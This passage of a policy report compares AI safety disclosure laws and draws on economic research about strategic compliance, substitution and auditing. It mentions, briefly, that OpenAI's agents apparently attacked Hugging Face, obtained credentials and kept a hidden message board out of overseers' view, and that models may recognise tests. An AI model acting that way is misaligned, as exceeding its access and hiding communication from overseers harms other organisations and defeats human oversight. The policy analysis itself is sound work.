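The penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so it would take 400 violations to match one maximum fine under SB 53. But courts can count many violations when a company has made the same misleading statement to many people. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation, under the same law and a related one on false advertising. Bonta is also asking the court to make OpenAI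 return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. According to Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, the state also wants the court to force the company to change its practices.

If the case goes ahead, the state can demand internal records and question employees under oath. That could show what OpenAI knew about its test environment when it described the environment as secure, which outsiders can't learn from the published reports.

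## What do firms do instead when disclosure rules tighten?

A company that risks a lawsuit over a misleading safety report may start reporting honestly, or it may switch to a tactic the law does not cover. Economists call the second response substitution. The best evidence of it comes from American companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act reformed accounting rules in 2002.

### Changing the business instead of the accounts

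A manager who wants to report a higher profit can change the accounts, for example by assuming that unusually few customers will fail to pay their bills. She can also change the business, perhaps by cutting research, offering discounts to bring forward next year's sales, or making more goods than the company can sell.

Overproduction raises profit because accountants spread a factory's fixed costs over everything it makes. Suppose those costs are $1 million and the factory makes and sells 10,000 units. The whole $1 million counts against this year's profit. If the factory makes 20,000 units and still sells 10,000, accountants assign half of the fixed costs to the unsold goods, and profit is $500,000 higher. The accounts are accurate, but the company has spent money on goods that it may never sell.

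Cohen, Dey and Lys (2007), in *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, looked for both tactics at 8,157 companies between 1987 and 2005. To find manipulation in the accounts, they started with accruals:

accruals = reported profit − cash from operations

Every company has some accruals, so researchers predicted a normal level from each company's sales, equipment and industry, and treated the difference as a sign of manipulation. They also looked for signs of manipulation through business decisions, such as unusual production costs, cash flows and spending cuts. After the 2002 reforms, unusual accruals fell and unusual business decisions became more common. The same change appeared among the companies with the most reason to manipulate, those that had only just avoided a loss, matched the previous year's profit or met analysts' forecasts.

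Managers may have preferred to meet profit targets through business decisions because these are harder to challenge than accounting estimates. An auditor can question an optimistic estimate but has little say over whether a company cancels an advertising campaign. In a survey that Cohen and colleagues cite, 80% of participants said they would cut spending on items such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet a profit target.

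Cohen and colleagues do not attribute the change to the law alone, since the scandals had also made investors and auditors more watchful. Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, repeated the analysis and supported many of the conclusions. But they found that the trends depended partly on how they designed the test, and that the trade-off between accrual and real earnings management was weaker after the reforms. The suspicious shortage of small losses also disappeared after 2002. If companies had fully replaced one tactic with the other, they would still have turned small losses into small profits, so substitution was probably only partial.

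### Moving costs under another label

Many companies publish an adjusted profit that leaves out costs they consider unusual. In December 2001 the SEC warned companies about misleading adjustments, and from March 2003 it made them show how the adjusted figure differed from the official one.

Kolev, Marquardt and McVay (2008), in *SEC Scrutiny and the Evolution of Non-GAAP Reporting*, checked whether the costs companies left out of their adjusted earnings were really one-offs. Before the SEC intervened, each dollar left out predicted 55 cents of expenses over the next year, compared with 24 cents afterwards. For the 28 companies that stopped reporting adjusted earnings altogether, each dollar left out had predicted $1.71 of later expenses.

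But "special items", which readers expect to be one-off costs such as a major restructuring, became less reliable after the SEC acted, while the other costs that companies left out became more reliable. Kolev and colleagues infer that managers had relabelled ordinary costs as special items. For instance, they could include routine severance pay in a "restructuring charge".

The overall improvement was not statistically significant among companies with nearly complete records, but the decline in special items appeared in all three samples. The number of companies publishing adjusted figures fell temporarily, then rose steadily to a record high, according to Black and Christensen in *Policy implications of research on non-GAAP reporting*.

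OpenAI may have done something similar when it left the disputed promise about misalignment safeguards out of its official framework for SB 53. Regulators who read only that framework would miss the change, so they need to track each promise across all of a developer's documents.

### Leaving the reporting system

Some companies responded to the 2002 reforms by "going dark", which meant that they stopped filing accounts with the SEC although people could still trade their shares. A company could do this if it had fewer than 300 "holders of record". A broker holding shares for thousands of customers counted as one holder, so even a company with many investors could qualify.

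Leuz, Triantis and Wang (2008), in *Why Do Firms Go Dark?*, identified about 480 companies that went dark between 1998 and 2004, about 300 of them in the last two years. They estimate that about ten more companies a month went dark after the reforms, after accounting for the stock market and longer-term trends. Departures slowed when the SEC gave companies more time to comply with the expensive rules on internal controls, which strengthens the evidence linking the departures to the law.

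Many of these companies were small and struggling, so the cost of reporting was a believable reason to leave. But companies with weak boards, suspicious accruals and spare cash that managers could misuse were also more likely to go dark. Few of them then published even cheap information, such as website updates. Share prices fell by about 10% on average around the announcement, but less for banks, which still had to report to their own regulators. Leuz and colleagues conclude that some companies wanted to save money and others wanted to avoid scrutiny. *Disclosure policy* (Coles, 2008), a published discussion of the paper, suggests additional controls that could improve the analysis.

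Firms are also more likely to leave when leaving is easier. *Why Do Foreign Firms Leave U.S. Equity Markets?* reports a spike in departures after the SEC simplified the exit procedure for foreign companies in 2007.

An AI developer could avoid some duties by staying below a coverage threshold. It could also use its best model only internally, so that no model report is required.

### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

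A developer that must publish every test result can also avoid bad news by not running the test. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) model this argument mathematically in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. In *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1984) had earlier studied the case where testing costs nothing.

Suppose a new model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and its developer does not yet know which. The table gives invented profits in millions of dollars, before subtracting the cost of the test.

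| | Must publish results | May stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and finds the model safe | 12 | 12 |
| Tests and finds it dangerous | 4 | 6 |
| Average profit if it tests | 8 | 9 |
| Does not test | 7 | 6 |
| Gain from testing | 1 | 3 |

If developers must publish their test results, customers assume that a silent developer has not tested and poses an average risk, so it earns $7 million. If publishing is voluntary, customers suspect that some silent developers are hiding bad results, so a silent developer earns only $6 million. But a developer that finds a danger can then stay silent and earn $6 million, rather than publish and earn $4 million. Testing is therefore worth $3 million when publishing is voluntary and only $1 million when it is required, so a developer would pay for a $2 million test only if it could hide a bad result.

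Developers run fewer tests when they must disclose every result, but without that duty they publish only the good results. Polinsky and Shavell show that either system can be better for society and find no simple rule for predicting which.

Their argument assumes that the firm starts out knowing no more than its customers about the risk, can choose whether to test, and can prove a good result. It also assumes that customers bear the harm and buy less when they expect more of it, and that the government can discover hidden results, for example by subpoena, but does not control how much firms test. In the basic model, the problem disappears if firms must pay for all the harm they cause, because customers then have no reason to care about the risk.

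Only some of this applies to AI. Developers learn a lot about a model while training it, and many tests have commercial uses. A hacking test, for example, also measures programming skill, which a developer may want to advertise. A duty to publish results would probably deter developers most from running tests with little commercial value, such as a test of whether a model can coach a novice through making a pathogen. Liability would not fully solve this problem, because a catastrophe could cost far more than the developer could pay.

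### Requiring a minimum amount of testing

Regulators could make developers run certain tests as well as publish the results, so that they gain nothing by not testing, but real testing rules leave gaps. Polinsky and Shavell agree that a duty to disclose would not discourage testing if the government could regulate testing perfectly, and they give two examples of rules that fell short. American bicycle makers had to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and did not have to test how long the cables would last. Mattress makers had to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but did not have to check whether the smoke was toxic.

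Requiring a minimum test for AI would leave similar gaps. If regulators required a multiple-choice biology test, a developer could run it and never check whether the model could guide someone through a laboratory procedure. Required tests would also need to be demanding. *Test Design*, a theoretical paper, predicts that simple pass/fail tests will dominate when sellers choose what to reveal, and that raising the certification standard could give buyers better information.

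Developers would have to spend money and staff time on the required tests, and regulators would have to replace the tests as models improved. A developer might also run only the required tests. Regulators could limit this by letting an outside evaluator add tests for dangers that the standard set misses.

### Reports due on release day

The timing of a disclosure can also lower its quality. Developers often release models in a hurry, and when a report could delay a release, the safety team is under pressure to finish it regardless of the state of the evidence. Each new requirement gives the same staff more to do in the same few days.

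A release deadline also draws attention away from earlier risks. A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and during that time someone could steal the model or it could act against the developer's wishes. If formal safety work starts only near release, managers may come to treat unreleased models as safe. Strict release rules could even encourage a developer to keep its strongest models for internal use.

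Rules could instead require a public report every quarter, or within a month of a model's release. A quarterly report could also cover any internal model that has been much more capable than the developer's public models for longer than a set period. The developer would have time to investigate strange results, and a delay of a few months would protect its product plans.

The drawback is that people might use a dangerous model for weeks before anyone outside the company read about it. Regulators would in effect be judging the new model by tests of the previous one. This works if models improve gradually and the existing safeguards are strong enough for a somewhat more capable model. If AI begins to speed up AI research, even a quarter could be too long to wait. Regulators could combine the two approaches by requiring the main results before release and the full analysis at the end of the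 quarter.

### What AI developers have done so far

There is still little evidence that AI firms switch to other behavior when disclosure rules tighten. Some of this behavior has already occurred, but nobody has shown that disclosure laws caused it.

| Response | What has happened | What remains a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Testing less | Commercial deadlines have put testing teams under intense pressure | Developers will skip tests to avoid publishing the results |
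| Keeping doubts out of writing | No clear public case | Staff will avoid recording concerns that a court could later read |
| Using models internally first | OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face before their public release | Developers will delay releases to avoid reporting |
| Heavy redaction | California alleges that OpenAI gave investigators redacted messages | Developers will black out embarrassing results in public reports |

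The prediction about written doubts is plausible because a plaintiff could use a frank memo as evidence. If a tester writes that the biology evaluation was too weak, the company's lawyers may prefer that she raise such concerns in a meeting. But then the next team would have no memo to learn from. OpenAI could reconstruct the Hugging Face attack only because it had kept detailed records. A law could require developers to keep test logs and record serious disagreements, so that a missing record would itself be a violation.

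The attack also shows why some duties should begin before a model's release. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI afterwards asked California to require monitoring for serious incidents during model training and evaluation. This would cover dangers that a release-day report cannot, but monitoring alone would not make the developer's findings public.

### Do disclosure mandates work at all?

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that disclosure mandates usually fail because people do not read, understand or use the information. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* is similarly sceptical of SB 53. It points out that financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash and that nutrition labels have not ended obesity. It also objects that the law sets no testing method, does not define an adequate risk assessment, and lets developers release models that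 fail their own tests.

Disclosure was not enough to prevent the 2008 crash or obesity, but it may still have had some effect. To find out, researchers need to compare organizations that had to disclose with similar ones that did not, and American water suppliers allow such a comparison. In 1996 Congress required local water suppliers to send customers a yearly report listing contaminants and any violations of health standards. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people had to mail it to every household, while smaller ones could use less direct methods.

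Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, followed 517 drinking water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Those that had to mail water quality reports cut their violations by 30–44%. In a later summary, *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, they reported that the more serious health violations fell by 40–57%. Before the disclosure rule, large suppliers had broken the standards about once every two years on average.

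Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022) found a similar effect nationally in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* They estimate that disclosure reduced health violations by about a third and that the effect lasted at least four years. Requiring suppliers to disclose seemed to matter more than requiring them to mail the report.

A water supplier could avoid an alarming report about bacteria by adding more disinfectant, but disinfection creates chemicals that may cause cancer. Baker and colleagues also tested for this substitution and found no evidence of it.

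However, suppliers did avoid violations in another way, by taking extra water samples. Suppose a supplier breaks the rule if more than 5% of its samples contain bacteria, and three of its first 40 do, which is 7.5%. If it takes 20 more samples and all are clean, the share falls to 5% and there is no violation, although the water is no cleaner. *Sampling Out* (Bennear, Jessoe and Olmstead, 2009) found evidence of this in Massachusetts. Extra sampling could explain the effect of the reports only if it became more common after the reports began. Baker and colleagues could not check this nationally because they would have needed paper records from more than 46,000 suppliers. The national estimate is also less certain because states failed to report about a quarter of health violations to the EPA.

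Few customers can switch water suppliers, so competition probably did not cause the improvement. Bennear and Olmstead first thought that suppliers feared public complaints. The national results did not vary with customers' income or politics, and Baker and colleagues now think it more likely that preparing the reports led suppliers to improve their procedures. If so, disclosure can help even when few people read it.

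This is good evidence that mandates can change conduct, but it is less encouraging for SB 53. Water suppliers had to measure specific contaminants against legal limits, and Bennear and Olmstead describe disclosure as a complement to those limits. California's AI developers, by contrast, write their own thresholds and choose most of their tests.

### Protecting large companies and dangerous details

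Another objection is that costly rules protect the companies that can best afford them. OpenAI has said its new safeguards required substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that extending such requirements to smaller developers could create a "moat" around established ones, but he accepted that the protections might be necessary.

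Smaller companies were more likely to go dark, meaning they stopped reporting publicly, which supports part of this worry. Many reporting costs are fixed, so they weigh more on a small company. SB 53 largely avoids this problem because its heaviest duties fall on large developers. If legislators extended those duties to smaller developers with dangerous models, they could reduce the burden by paying for shared testing facilities instead of lowering the standard.

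Secrecy is harder to deal with because some test results would help someone build a weapon. The regulator could discourage excessive redaction by comparing a random sample of redacted passages with the developer's stated reasons, much like the back-checks in Gujarat. No AI regulator has published the results of such a check, so nobody outside the companies knows how many redactions protect the public rather than the developer.

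## How do current AI disclosure laws compare with this evidence?

A regulator can check a redaction only if it can see the original text. EU officials receive developers' reports unredacted, unless national security law forbids it. California, New York and Illinois let developers redact what they publish if they keep the full version for five years. Illinois also requires an outside auditor's report, but the state receives a redacted version of that report too.

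The table compares the four sets of rules. The California column is based on GovBuddy's copy of the final law, *SB 53* (2025), and the New York column is based on the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended. The other two columns are based on the texts from the Illinois General Assembly and Samwald and colleagues.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
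|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the report, and who picks the checker | No required check | No required check | A yearly auditor, picked and paid by the developer | The AI Office, plus outside evaluators picked by the developer |
| Minimum standard for tests or elicitation | None | None | None | "State-of-the-art" tests, including open-ended ones |
| Must the developer list every test it ran? | No | No | No | No, but it must give all results relevant to the risks |
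| Explaining revisions | Justification of material changes | Same as California | Same as California | Changelog covering how and why |
| Filed privately | Summaries of internal-use risks, incident reports | Same as California | Same as California | Full framework and model reports, incident reports |
| Internal use | In the framework and private summaries | Same as California | Same as California | In the framework and risk assessments, but no model report before market release |
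| Who can demand more information | Attorney General, by subpoena | New state office, by regulation | State can request the redacted audit report | AI Office, which can also test models |

### Who checks the reports

Illinois gives auditors some independence from the developers they audit. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor's report must name the people who did the work, describe their methods and disclose their conflicts of interest. The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on company premises without taking notes.

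But the developer still picks and pays the auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. Illinois also lacks Gujarat's three-year limit, and a developer that dislikes a critical audit can hire a different auditor the next year. Illinois's law provides for no back-checks and no body like the PCAOB to inspect the auditors. Illinois and New York charge large developers a share of the cost of administering their laws, so either state could collect auditors' fees similarly.

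The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says the Illinois audit is meant to confirm that companies comply with their own standards. The statute is slightly broader, because the auditor must check compliance with the whole section on frameworks and reports, including its ban on materially misleading statements. An auditor could therefore examine whether a model report left out an alarming test result, though a cautious one might only confirm that the developer published each document and followed its framework.

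In the EU, outside evaluators test the model itself. According to the entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a company that signs the Code must use them unless its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. The company must explain its choice of evaluator to the AI Office. An evaluator that depends financially on the company does not count as independent, but the Code does not settle whether an ordinary testing fee creates such dependence.

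After release, the company must also give other independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings, and normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days.

The "similarly safe" exemption could reward weak elicitation. Suppose an older model that already complies scored 40% on a quick hacking benchmark, and a new one would score 55% with good tools. If the developer tests the new model without those tools and it scores 39%, it looks no more dangerous than the old one. If the developer could show the same for every other risk, it could skip the outside evaluators, the public summary and the six-monthly updates. The Code guards against this by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks and a safety margin for measurement error. The developer must also justify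 the exemption to the AI Office, whose officials might notice the weak test.

### What the developer must test and report

None of the state laws sets a minimum standard for a safety test. New York requires a more detailed framework than California does, but a developer can still describe a poor test in detail. The Code requires a company to compare a model's risks when safeguards are in place with its risks when testers have fully drawn out its abilities. This comparison addresses the problem Bowen and colleagues found with reports that gave only refusal rates. The company must also leave a safety margin in case its testers did not draw out everything the model can do.

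The EU also comes closest to requiring a full list of tests, although the company decides which results are "relevant" to its model's risks. The company must keep detailed records of the evaluations it conducts under the Code and of the key decisions in its risk assessment, and provide them if the AI Office asks. An official who suspects that a test is missing can therefore ask for specific records. But the records might not include tests that the company never treated as part of its formal assessment.

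The Code requires five random transcripts from each relevant evaluation, which is too few to expose many faults. If a software error spoiled 10% of a model's attempts, the chance that five random transcripts would include a spoiled attempt is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. With 50 transcripts, it would be over 99%. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, but the company selects the transcripts.

A company that signs the Code must also review its framework at least once a year and record each time it failed to follow the framework and why. The state laws do not require developers to list these failures, although an Illinois auditor must describe any material deviations.

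SB 53 and the Code both contain general instructions that could be used against strategic compliance. Signatories to the Code are supposed to interpret every commitment in light of its objective, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks. Under SB 53, courts should construe the law "liberally" to achieve its purposes. A judge could use that instruction to decide that a technically true statement was misleading, but it would be harder to use it to impose a minimum test that legislators left out.

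### Internal use and incidents

The states cover unreleased models better than the EU does in one respect, because a large developer must send them regular summaries of internal risks even if it never releases the model. Under the EU's Code, a company must assess risks throughout development, but it must send the AI Office a model report only when it puts the model on the market. That report must describe how the company has used the model to develop or test other models, but the information may be out of date by then.

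The Code is stronger on incidents. It gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they learn their model was involved, and it explicitly includes cyberattacks. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July 2026, so a company in its position would apparently have had to report by 25 July. California's reporting rule did not cover the attack.

The Code also eases the pressure of a release deadline by letting a company send its full model report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith. The company must still send an interim report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable.

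### Who can ask for more

The EU can do more than ask AI providers for information. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, says that since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission can evaluate models before release and restrict access to them. The AI Office began with requests for information, sending the first formal ones on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

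SB 53 does not give California's Office of Emergency Services the power to demand the test results behind a summary. The Attorney General can subpoena records, as he did in the OpenAI investigation, but clarifying an ambiguous score through a lawsuit or investigation is slow. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes every year, but only to the definitions that decide which models and developers the law covers.

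New York has more room to improve its rules without new legislation. Its new office may consider further reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. The statute's examples include sending frameworks to the office and reporting more information after an incident. The office could perhaps also require a list of tests, although a developer might challenge this in court as going beyond what legislators intended. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three state laws have created a de facto national standard. If so, a new duty in New York would probably change what developers publish everywhere.

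### Why California chose flexible duties

Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" behind SB 53. Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public unprotected from serious risks. California chose to collect evidence from companies first and use it to write better rules later. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Governor of California, 2025) presented the law as a way to "both boost innovation and protect public safety".

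Testing methods change fast enough to make detailed rules risky. If legislators had defined an adequate test as one with a budget of one million tokens, developers could now cite the law to defend results that miss much of what newer models can do. A rule requiring developers to describe whatever test they used does not go out of date in this way.

Besides detailed testing rules, California dropped a requirement for third-party audits that was in the July 2025 version of the bill. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, a Senate analysis, describes Assembly amendments of 5 September that established the present act, with its frameworks, model reports and incident reports. A developer now only has to disclose its use of outside assessors, and it could truthfully report that it used none.

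Requiring audits would not necessarily have made the law less flexible, because auditors could have checked whatever testing methods developers were using at the time. Legislators had other reasons to hesitate, including a shortage of qualified auditors. Illinois partly addresses this shortage by delaying its audits until 2028. Industry lobbying may also have played a part, since Winshell reported that it led California's legislators to give up other safety provisions.

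SB 53 requires less than its introduction recommends. In the introduction, lawmakers call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" because they found some companies' voluntary reports inconsistent or insufficient. Yet the law lets each company choose its tests and reporting format, and only encourages developers to match the industry's best reporting.

### When a weak framework is enough

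A developer can satisfy the state laws by writing a weak framework and following it. Suppose developer A promises to run one multiple-choice biology test without tools on every model, and does so. Developer B promises five demanding tests and an outside evaluation, but runs only four of the tests before one release. If both frameworks address the ten required subjects, A has complied, while B has broken its framework and could face a fine. An Illinois auditor would report B's failure and could give A a clean result, even though readers would learn far more from B's report.

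Public frameworks offer some protection, because critics can see how little A has promised. New York's office might also decide that A's framework is not detailed enough. But neither public criticism nor that decision would require A to run a better test.

The EU Code holds developers to a shared standard that can change as research advances. It defines "best practice" as the methods that developers of advanced models accept as the best available, and "state of the art" as the forefront of research, which goes beyond best practice. If AISI showed that a new elicitation technique revealed much more hacking ability, a company that ignored the technique would find it harder to call its tests state of the art, even with no change to the Code's text.

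An official still has to decide whether a particular test meets the standard, and the company will usually know more about the test than the official does. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit has 36 staff. If eight companies each released four covered models a year, the unit would have just over one employee per report. That is enough to read every report closely, but probably not to repeat many of the tests.

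### Proposals for change

In their November 2026 report, Ziosi and colleagues treat SB 53 as a first step and focus on implementing it. They want California to strengthen its ability to evaluate models, get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research. If that happened, a developer might never release its most dangerous model, and its quarterly summary could describe a model it had already replaced. Michael Chen, who helped write the report, now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the summaries.

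OpenAI made a narrower proposal in August, after the Hugging Face attack. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, it was the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law, which it had once opposed. OpenAI wants SB 53 to:

- cover frontier models during training and evaluation;
- make developers monitor those models for potential serious incidents, meaning conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information;
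- strengthen cybersecurity throughout development, so that models cannot get around the developer's own controls.

The monitoring duty would clearly have applied by 10 July, when an agent found credentials for Hugging Face. It may not have covered the agents' hidden message board in May and June, because the board was on OpenAI's own system, though the cybersecurity duty might have. Neither duty would require a developer to disclose an alarming biology result or a weak test, so the proposal would be better at exposing accidents than at exposing strategic compliance.

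EU governments are considering closer supervision. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. The teams could see internal models and abandoned tests that companies never report. But they would depend on the company's staff for daily help, which could make them reluctant to criticize the company.

Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of the choices behind a safety claim. Companies would disclose what they mean by "safe", what they count as a conclusive evaluation and how they decide to stop testing, but they would remain free to make those choices themselves. This would help readers see whether a developer stopped testing after a fixed number of attempts or when extra attempts no longer raised the score. The taxonomy alone wouldn't stop a developer from choosing its explanation after seeing the result. To prevent that, the developer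 would need to record the choice in advance.

Regulators could also use securities law. Listed companies already have to tell investors about material risks, and the SEC can question vague disclosures. It could ask a listed AI developer for the test results behind its warnings. Executives who certify the company's financial reports would then have a personal reason to ask where the safety claims came from.

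Securities law, however, protects investors, and a risk to strangers may not be material to a company's shareholders. The state AI laws have almost the opposite focus, because none of them counts a fall in share value as property damage. Securities rules would also miss many developers that have not sold shares to the public. Securities rules could therefore add to a safety law but not replace one.

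### Which older findings carry over to AI

Unlike pollution and profit, AI danger has no agreed unit of measurement. Perhaps the closest equivalent is AISI's measure of hacking ability in hours of skilled human work, but even that rose sevenfold when testers gave the models a larger token budget. Inspectors would not expect a chimney's emissions to depend so heavily on how much effort they put into measuring them.

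Findings that rely on a precise second measurement are therefore the hardest to apply to AI. Reynaert and Sallee could calculate how far carmakers had exaggerated because official and road tests both measured litres of fuel. If two AI evaluators get different scores, the reason may instead be that one is more skilled or that the model recognized one of the tests.

The small number of developers also makes it hard to learn which rules work. In Gujarat, researchers could divide 473 plants between two systems. If an AI regulator assigned evaluators to three of six developers and let the other three choose their own, the assigned evaluators might report the three highest danger scores, but that would happen by chance one time in 20. A smaller difference between the groups would be almost no evidence that assigning evaluators had changed the scores.

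A regulator could get better evidence by randomly assigning tasks, rather than companies, to evaluators. Suppose it splits 200 hacking tasks at random between an evaluator the developer chose and one the regulator assigned, and the model completes 30% of the first evaluator's tasks and 50% of the second's. If the two evaluators were equally effective, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The result would not show whether the developer's evaluator was lenient or less skilled, but the same pattern across several developers would be informative.

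AI also changes faster than most systems researchers have studied. The Gujarat experiment lasted two years, and American auditors' work improved in the year after inspectors criticized it. In that time, an AI developer may replace both its model and its tests. Evidence about how organizations behave should stay useful longer than evidence about a particular measurement, because a lenient auditor is likely to stay lenient when the benchmark changes.

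Many of the older studies, including those of air monitors and toxic chemicals, relied on public data. The EU keeps the most detailed reports on AI models confidential, so outside researchers cannot check them for similar patterns. The AI Office would have to check the reports itself or give trusted researchers access.

| Older finding | What it depended on | How well it carries over to AI |
|---|---|---|
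| Firms mislead by reporting only good results | Freedom to choose what to report | Very well |
| Rating agencies were more generous when issuers paid | Many judgments by a few raters | Fairly well |
| Inspections improved audits | Inspectors who could judge the work | Fairly well, if regulators can hire experts |
| Water suppliers improved after they had to disclose | Fixed legal limits and required measurements | Poorly without required tests |
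| Accuracy bonuses made auditors more honest | A reliable second measurement | Poorly until evaluators get consistent results |
| Bunching revealed manipulation | Many reports judged against one threshold | Very poorly |

The finding on selective reporting applies best to AI because it depends mainly on arithmetic, which is the same whether a test measures blood pressure or hacking ability. The Chatbot Arena study also found AI companies publishing only the scores they preferred, so the evidence does not come only from other industries.

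Research on credit ratings and company audits is a better guide to AI than research on pollution in one important way, because raters and auditors also had to make difficult judgments without a physical measurement. The study of bond ratings covered only two agencies, so the effect of who pays can appear without hundreds of firms. But researchers could eventually see which borrowers defaulted and which companies had to correct their accounts, whereas nobody wants to wait for the equivalent evidence on the worst AI risks.
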